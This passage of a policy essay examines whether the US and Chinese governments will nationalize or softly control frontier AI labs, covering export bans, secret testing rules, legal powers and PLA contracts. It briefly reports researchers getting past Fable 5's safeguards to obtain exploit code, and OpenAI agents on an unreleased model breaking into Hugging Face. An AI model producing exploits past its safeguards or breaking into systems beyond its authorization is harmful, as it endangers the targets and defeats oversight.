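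The nuclear example also shows how much power a government can give one person. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority. Harris and Harris, who favor planning for a project, worry that a political appointee in charge of superintelligence could end up with more power than any leader in history. Preventing this would require independent checks like those Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Secrecy makes such checks harder to build, because fewer people know enough to object.

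Bostrom would keep AGI in companies whose shares people worldwide could buy. Governments would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. Rich and powerful shareholders would then have a personal reason to oppose nationalization, and rival countries could invest in the leading company instead of racing it.

He also argues that this would be fairer, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans make up 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared a nationalized project equally and everyone else got nothing, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom's rough estimate for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

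The arithmetic is right, but it's a weak reason to prefer companies, since both figures describe extreme inequality, with the poorest people owning almost nothing. His plan also looks hard to carry out in 2026. It might let investors from a foreign country hold up to 20 percent of an American AGI company, but in June the administration was trying to stop foreigners from even using Anthropic's best models.

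### Calls for public ownership

Much of the talk in 2026 about nationalizing AI concerned wealth and democracy. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that the public should own AI because companies built it from humanity's collective work, and that any bailout of the industry should mean nationalization. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defended government stakes in major companies for their civic benefits.

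In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country couldn't leave to oligarchs. He objected that a bill drafted by Anthropic would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. His premise is close to Aschenbrenner's, though Ackerman worries more about the companies' owners than about China.

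Nationalization would put the labs under the same government that demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. In Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Phillip Torrone, who runs the electronics company Adafruit, compares that dispute to the treatment of Manhattan Project scientists who tried to set conditions on the bomb's use. Anyone who wants public ownership for democratic reasons would need a way to stop the president and the Pentagon from taking control of what the public owns.

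The idea of a smaller stake drew unlikely support. On June 5, President Trump said of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). But David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to public funds, according to the Financial Times (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The news site Techdirt accused Republicans of hypocrisy in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026).

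It isn't clear how far any talks about government stakes in AI companies got. In June, Thierer cited reports that officials had held preliminary discussions with companies including Anthropic. A month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such discussions. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview published around October 1, Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

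A 5 percent stake in frontier AI companies would bring the government money, but the companies would still train the models, hold the weights and decide on releases. A 50 percent stake could give the government control, depending on the shares' voting rights. But a government-controlled company can operate openly and compete with others, so even that arrangement would be very different from a secret project to beat China.

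### The forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology and the mood in Washington have held up well. He expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue by about 2026, and Nvidia alone has sold far more than that. He also expected models to frighten officials, perhaps by hacking, which is roughly what happened with Mythos Preview.

He also expected people in power to start talking about a Manhattan Project around now. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" as early as February 2025. Hegseth's threat to use emergency powers against Anthropic came a year later. By late April 2026, several senators had proposed legislation that would make federal agencies study options including "potential nationalization", and Altman, Elon Musk and Palantir's Alex Karp had all spoken publicly about the possibility.

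Aschenbrenner's predictions about institutions have not come true so far. The labs haven't merged, Congress hasn't appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power, and there is no sign that a core team has moved to a secret site. The trillion-dollar cluster is also a long way off, since Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the largest, has cost about 4 percent of that amount so far. He wanted a coalition of democracies, but the June restrictions on Anthropic's models applied to allies' citizens too. His window for the project runs to 2028, so it's too early to say he was wrong about it.

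The Pentagon signed contracts with the leading labs in July 2025, more than a year earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. No lab has stayed far ahead for long, and the Pentagon blacklisted one of the leaders, whereas AI 2027 depicts one clear leader growing steadily closer to the White House.

Two years after the commission's recommendation, the closest thing to the program it proposed is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. In the order creating the mission, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it is a public program that relies on private partners and has offered researchers little money by the labs' standards.

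### How likely is a project by the end of 2028?

Published odds are scarce. After the commission's report, a participant in the online discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) pointed to a question about a "Manhattan-like" US project on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money. Few people had traded on it, so its price would have been little better than a handful of personal opinions. The answer to such questions also depends heavily on their wording, since a cabinet secretary has already used the name and a question that required only that would already resolve to yes.

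Under a stricter definition, a Manhattan-style project would be a single, secret, state-directed effort with most of the country's frontier computing and many of its best researchers. The chance that the United States will have one by the end of 2028 is roughly 5 percent. That estimate multiplies three rough guesses: a 40 percent chance of an AI disaster or spying scandal serious enough for a president to consider such a project, a 25 percent chance that the president then chooses a takeover over stricter rules and more guards, and a 50 percent chance that the project is then running in time. Raising the first two guesses to 80 and 50 percent would give 20 percent.

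The need to build secure data centers would delay a Manhattan-style project. The largest data centers take about two years to build, so a secure site begun in January 2027 would open in early 2029. The government could move faster by taking over existing data centers, but Harris and Harris report that teams studying the problem have so far concluded that nobody can upgrade those to the necessary level of security. A project that started quickly would therefore lack that security, which is one of the main reasons for having the project.

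Aschenbrenner's looser version, in which the labs remain private and do their most sensitive work under government security, is several times more likely. Officials could introduce it one contract or security rule at a time, without a merger or a purchase.

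## How much control has the US government gained over private labs without owning them?

In 2024 two AI governance researchers, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, predicted that the US government would gain control over the labs without buying or seizing them. They called this soft nationalization. They expected officials to add a rule or a contract as each new security worry came up, until it was hard to tell whether the government was regulating the companies or running them.

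Cheng and Katzke listed 13 groups of measures, which they called policy levers. Some let officials monitor a lab, help manage it or bring it into government projects. Others limit its research, customers, products or computing. A lab might also have to vet its staff, keep some research secret, meet security standards and contain its most dangerous models. The financial levers are government shareholdings and special taxes. Most levers have mild and severe versions. For instance, a government could ask for a list of a lab's customers or decide who they are.

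One view was that the government would take over a lab completely only as a last resort. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built AI into the rest of their businesses, so the state couldn't easily remove the lab and leave the company intact. Shareholders would fight a takeover in court, and Washington had favored private enterprise for decades. The government also wouldn't need ownership, because it mainly wants control over hacking, weapons and what reaches China, and it can get that without controlling a company's office software.

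A critic objected that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as a normal technology, and that a president who thought superintelligence was close would find a way around lawsuits and share prices. Cheng and Katzke replied that politicians would take years to become that alarmed and would try smaller measures in the meantime. The events of 2026 fit that reply, although no president has yet been alarmed enough to test the objection.

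### A voluntary scheme with a classified test

The government was testing unreleased models before Executive Order 14409. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian science agency. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

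The June 2 order moved the main decision, which models are covered, to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency. The director uses the classified hacking test and consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. A developer can ask for a decision while still working on a model. The government gets early access for up to 30 days, followed by a limited release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

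The White House order's statement ruling out mandatory licensing covers only what "this section" authorizes, and another section preserves every power that departments have under other laws. Officials can't cite the order to block a model, but they can still block one if another law allows it, and the Commerce Department found such a law ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos had fewer and was for selected organizations working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

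On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter in which Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it not to let any foreign national use either model without a license. The ban applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report on the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

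Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed the Amazon technique was the reason, and argued that if officials recalled every model with such a narrow flaw, nearly all new releases would stop. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the ban did not remove the danger, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check.

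The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce has used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

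Its legal basis is doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, which doesn't obviously justify locking out Canadians. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a more basic problem. Giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil can count as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Fable users receive answers but never see the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

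The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on their computers, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay's argument is stronger, but a judge might defer to the government on national security.

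Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process in the statute and whether it had tested other companies' models to the same standard. A legal technology company sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, before a court could rule, which left it free to try the same legal theory on another model.

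The ban ended in stages. On June 26 Commerce let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promised the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, and significant computing power.

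Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, the kind of language an official uses to describe granting a license.

The government got OpenAI to delay a broad launch by asking, without sending a letter. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, attributes this to pressure from the administration and quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". Officials cleared a broad launch on about July 8, so the delay was shorter than Anthropic's.

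### Rules that companies had to memorize

In early August, officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios reported in September that the companies had been working largely from memory since then. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

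People briefed on the August meetings told Axios that covered models are closed models (ones whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified test may contain a precise threshold.

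During a review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. "Employees would be limited from accessing models", Axios reported, without specifying whose employees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, officials might be able to use a model more freely than its developer for up to a month. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, when the companies' staff have usually been using them for months, so the limit would come too late to prevent most internal use.

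Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that all this amounts to licensing. He accepts that no single step created such a system, but says that together the steps let officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. The ban on Fable showed companies what might happen if they refused. Conner cites OpenAI's delay two weeks later as evidence that they understood.

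Conservatives had reached the same conclusion earlier. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an involuntary licensing regime and added that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company had to do to pass. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies can share covered models with foreign governments.

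Conner is right about the effect. This system lacks the published conditions and the way to appeal that come with an ordinary license, so it gives officials more discretion than the formal licensing that the order ruled out. It also depends on labs fearing a power that courts might not uphold. The clearest test would come if a leading lab released a covered model against officials' wishes.

### The Super Intelligence Force

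President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that this puts the head of the spy agencies in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair.

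The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, or until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the assignments so far. The president's science advisers will write a report on cyber risks, biological risks and control of models. Michael will build an early-warning system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton will help run a working group on a pledge that AI executives signed with Trump in September and that he calls "morally binding".

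The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. So far the task force has a deadline but no evident power of its own to punish anyone. Its importance depends on whether its members use their own departments' powers, as Lutnick did in June.

### Public stakes and the Blackburn draft

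Public shares in the labs would add ownership to this control, whether the public held half of each large company, as Senator Sanders has proposed, or 5 percent, as Sam Altman has. Two earlier deals show that a larger stake doesn't always bring more power. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, partly in exchange for grants it had already promised, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had taken a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. That share pays nothing, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants.

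A golden share in a lab could give the president a veto over releases or foreign customers for almost no money. It would be closer to soft nationalization than Altman's plan, which is mainly about sharing profits.

A discussion draft on AI that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026 would make officials study "potential nationalization" as one option for preventing or managing superintelligence. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the same phrase. It would also have the Energy Department test advanced models and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying one without taking part in the testing. This mandatory testing would change much more than a study of nationalization would, because it would require by law what officials now get through a voluntary scheme.

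### How many levers has the government used?

The table applies Cheng and Katzke's list to the government's actions up to early December 2026, with some of their groups combined.

| Lever | What the government has done | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Tests of unreleased models | Voluntary on paper |
| Management | No official is known to help run a lab | Not used |
| Government projects | Pentagon contracts and the Genesis Mission | Contract |
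| Limits on research | Reported requests to pause mathematical work related to encryption | Request |
| Limits on customers and release | The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ban; the delay of GPT-5.6 | Legal order; request |
| Limits on computing | None known for American labs | Not used |
| Limits on staff | Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to two models | Legal order, since lifted |
| Secrecy of research | Anthropic and OpenAI withheld code-breaking methods after consulting officials | Agreement |
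| Security and containment | Secure storage and access logs during reviews | Voluntary on paper |
| Shareholding | Proposals | Not used |
| Special taxes | Proposals | Not used |

The government has gained much more control over who can use a finished model than over how labs make one. It doesn't appoint the labs' managers, allocate their chips or approve their training runs. For now, a lab can decide on its own to train a model far more dangerous than Mythos.

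### How far could existing law reach?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders and direct scarce materials and facilities to national defense. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly for routine supplies, so the power to prioritize orders is well tested. Officials could probably use it to put a government order for chips or cloud computing ahead of other customers' orders.

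Using the act to force a lab to change its model is much more doubtful. Hegseth threatened to do this to Anthropic in February but didn't. Under Commerce's rules, a company may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied, since it didn't sell a version of Claude without its two remaining restrictions. Commerce can override those exceptions, but no court has decided whether it could do so to make a company retrain an AI model.

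The act also lets the government demand information. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it. A future president could try the same thing, which would be a much smaller step than forcing a lab to change its product.

Officials can't simply declare a lab's research secret, because government rules let them classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. This helps explain why the administration reportedly asked labs to pause work on encryption instead of ordering them to.

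The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work. If a security agency objects to publication, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and about 6,000 such orders are in force. In 1978 the NSA's objections led to orders on a professor's cipher device and a private inventor's voice scrambler, but the government withdrew both after public protests. Officials can impose an order only if someone has applied for a patent, and labs usually keep their best training methods secret instead of patenting them.

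The Atomic Energy Act goes further by making information about how to design nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone comes up with it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file. The main court test of this "born secret" rule came in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

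A model that worked out a nuclear bomb design could produce born-secret text, and officials might argue that its weights contain born-secret data. Nobody has tested that argument. The born-secret rule doesn't cover better ways to train models or break codes, so Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI. That law would raise First Amendment problems. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

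The law on outright seizure is clearer. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he couldn't without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act then allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president who seized a lab today would probably lose in court unless Congress had passed a new law authorizing it.

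Even with such a law, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at market value. A leading lab is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, several times the annual intelligence budget. Copying the weights instead might still require compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the same clause. But courts rarely award compensation for a short ban on selling a product. The government can therefore restrict a model for almost nothing, while taking over the company that made it would be extremely expensive, which is a strong reason to expect more soft nationalization.

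### Too much control or too little?

Free-market critics think the government has already gone too far. AEI, a conservative think tank, warns that government vetting would protect established companies from new competitors. The James Madison Institute, in Florida, worries that officials who control a lab's access to revenue can demand concessions, including over what its models are allowed to output. Conner shares that concern. He points out that under secret rules, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee.

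Supporters of government review can argue that a model with Mythos's hacking ability could do serious damage before Congress passed a law. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Conner also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. The delays have been short, at 18 days for Fable and about 12 for GPT-5.6. These are good reasons to have an emergency power, but not to keep its rules secret.

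Other critics think the system is too weak. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers can decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order's test measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking could fall outside it. Open models are exempt, although anyone can download their weights and the Chinese ones are not far behind the American frontier.

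The framework also does little about models that companies use internally. In July, OpenAI agents running on an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent that. According to Axios, the final copy of the framework, which officials presented in August, had no process for publicly reporting such incidents. The new task force has since promised a system for reporting them to the government.

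Defenders can answer that a weak scheme is a start. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any mandatory system would have to be built on a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. That seems right, provided Congress eventually builds on it. Until then, both criticisms can be true, since officials have wide discretion over the few models they review and almost none over the rest. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would address part of this by moving oversight to a civilian-led system. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, arguing that AI governance shouldn't be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

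### What becomes secret when the labs stay private

Under this arrangement, the public knows who trains the best models and can eventually use most of them. The government's part is much harder to see. The cyber test and some of the ways agencies use the models are classified, the framework is unpublished, and the full list of trusted partners is unknown. When a release is late, outsiders often can't tell whether the company found a fault, officials objected, or an agency wanted longer exclusive access to the model.

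So far, the government has been bad at keeping this kind of secret. Anthropic announced the Fable ban the day it received the letter, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Axios had the framework's main points on the day of the White House briefing. Companies with millions of customers have to explain why a product has disappeared, and their employees talk to reporters.

That protection is weaker for actions that leave the product on sale unchanged, since customers wouldn't notice them. Officials could ask a lab to abandon a line of research, give an agency a less restricted copy of a model or delay something it hadn't announced. A lab that wanted contracts and quick approvals would have little reason to complain. The reported requests to pause work on encryption are an example.

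## Where does the frontier lie in China?

Companies train China's best models too. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that to their knowledge commercial labs, not the government, build the country's most capable models. They draw on thousands of purchasing documents from the Chinese military. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), also credited China's "commercial and academic AI sectors" with narrowing the gap in language models.

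Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among three companies, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. The Chinese companies have odder origins than the American labs, and most have private owners.

| Developer | Where it came from | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A side project at a hedge fund | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has control |
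| Alibaba | Online shopping | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong |
| Moonshot AI | A startup founded in 2023 | Founders and investors, including Alibaba |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University | Shareholders in Hong Kong, with local government funds among its backers |
| ByteDance | TikTok and other apps | Founders, staff and foreign investment funds |
| Meituan | Food delivery | Shareholders in Hong Kong |

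Government bodies also hold "golden shares" of about 1 percent in some ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries. ByteDance's came with a board seat.

### How far behind are they?

The usual measure is how long a Chinese model takes to match the score of an earlier American one. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing center, CAISI, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

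Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40 percent less. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so K3 reached about the same level on that index roughly three months later.

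Kimi K3 is probably less capable than its benchmark scores suggest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*) thinks so, and puts it at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, the ability that most worries American officials. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

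*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent. On Epoch AI's index, where the best models score about 160 and OpenAI's have gained roughly a point a month, 3 percent would be about five months of progress.

Released Chinese models therefore trail released American ones by a fair estimate of four to eight months. The gap with the American labs' internal models is longer, unless Chinese labs also withhold their own models for months.

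Chinese models' lag behind American ones may be about to grow. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to train rival models on their models' answers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the lag at up to nine months.

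### Steering without owning

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China's party-state seldom needs to own a company because it has so many other ways to direct one. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalize its labs overnight, which the article calls partly true and mostly misleading.

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to register it with the internet regulator and test it first. Under a 2024 standard, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. But the rules exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public, so officials learn little from them about a lab's internal models.

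Computing power gives the state more leverage over the labs. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in data centers, and the current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing power. A lab that rents its chips from a state-owned company needs that company's cooperation for its next training run. Officials have also issued guidance to limit the labs' use of foreign chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on Chinese ones.

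Some of the pressure is on individuals. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets or that American officials would detain them. Some DeepSeek employees also reportedly had to hand in their passports. The travel guidance seems to have been informal, so it is hard to know how many people it covers.

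In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed formal export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad but could still serve foreigners through a website or app. Anything already public, in a paper or an open release, is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

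The draft is milder in one respect than Washington's June order against Anthropic, which barred foreigners from using two models. It would still give Beijing a say over which model weights leave the country. That could matter more as Chinese labs start to keep their best models proprietary, which Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says they seem to be doing.

The Cairo Review's essay argues that Beijing can compel a lab to cooperate much more easily than Washington can, but can't compel it to do frontier research. A lab that answered to bureaucrats could lose its best engineers and fall behind, even if the state gave it plenty of computing power. Chinese policy documents emphasize pay, talent and support for private firms, which suggests that officials know about this risk.

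### What military-civil fusion has achieved

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its defense industry to the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defense program. Under Xi, the policy mainly helps the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on civilian companies. It is also meant to make the state's arms makers compete. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals seem unchanged.

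The best data on China's military-civil fusion policy show the PLA acquiring AI through ordinary contracts, although American politicians often talk as if the policy put every Chinese company at the army's disposal. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, and the CSET team studied the 338 that had won at least two.

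Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But the state-owned companies got more than twice as much money, $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million, and 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned or had long ties to the military. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the electronics group CETC won 90, the most of any state-owned company.

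Private firms can win military work in China, though the old suppliers still get the big contracts. An earlier CSET study, from 2021, found that military-civil fusion was helping the PLA acquire commercial technology, but McFaul and colleagues say it's unclear whether the policy caused the pattern they found. The PLA would probably have gone to private companies for good AI anyway, as the Pentagon did without any such policy.

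The PLA contracts with published values came to $535.5 million over two years, about 1 percent of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. That total covers drones, robots and virtual reality as well as models. The contract notices leave out classified purchases, so they don't show the PLA's total spending.

### What the PLA asks for

Requests for bids give more detail than award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. PLA units wanted software to find American ships and submarines, make and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. One unit wanted AI to test the strength of encryption methods, apparently including a cipher that Japan's government used until 2013. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which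 suggests the units were asking for prototypes. The requests don't show whether anyone delivered a working system.

DeepSeek's release of a strong open model in January 2025 changed what PLA units asked for. By March the PLA was reportedly using DeepSeek in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). McFaul and Bresnick found that a unit in Anhui Province requested a system that month for training cyber specialists, which would connect to DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

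Sources differ on how common this is. In an investigation carried by CTech, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens that referred to DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices of all kinds a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that the foundation had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025) version of its story. The requests that CSET studied are no longer online, so outsiders have to trust the few analysts who saved copies.

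Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praise it because it runs on modest Chinese chips, which would make it suitable for drones and ships. Experts at the army's artillery academy found that DeepSeek's R1 model was too big for small platforms, and that a smaller one sometimes gave unstable answers, such as choosing targets too aggressively.

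### What military institutes build

The PLA's known in-house language models are built on models that others developed. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had made ChatBIT by training one of Meta's open Llama models on about 100,000 military dialogues. ChatBIT had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

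In December 2024, a state-owned defense institute applied for a patent on a military model trained on material from spies, intercepted signals and satellites, according to Recorded Future (2025). The application doesn't show that the institute built the model. If the institute did build it, the model could have a narrow advantage from secret data, like the one that Israel's Unit 8200 trained on phone calls.

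In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls forbid it to buy, to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. It planned to use small versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adapt such models but far too few to train a frontier one.

### Do the labs themselves work for the military?

The Cairo Review's essay says there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, have been deeply involved in their country's military-industrial complex. It also says that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

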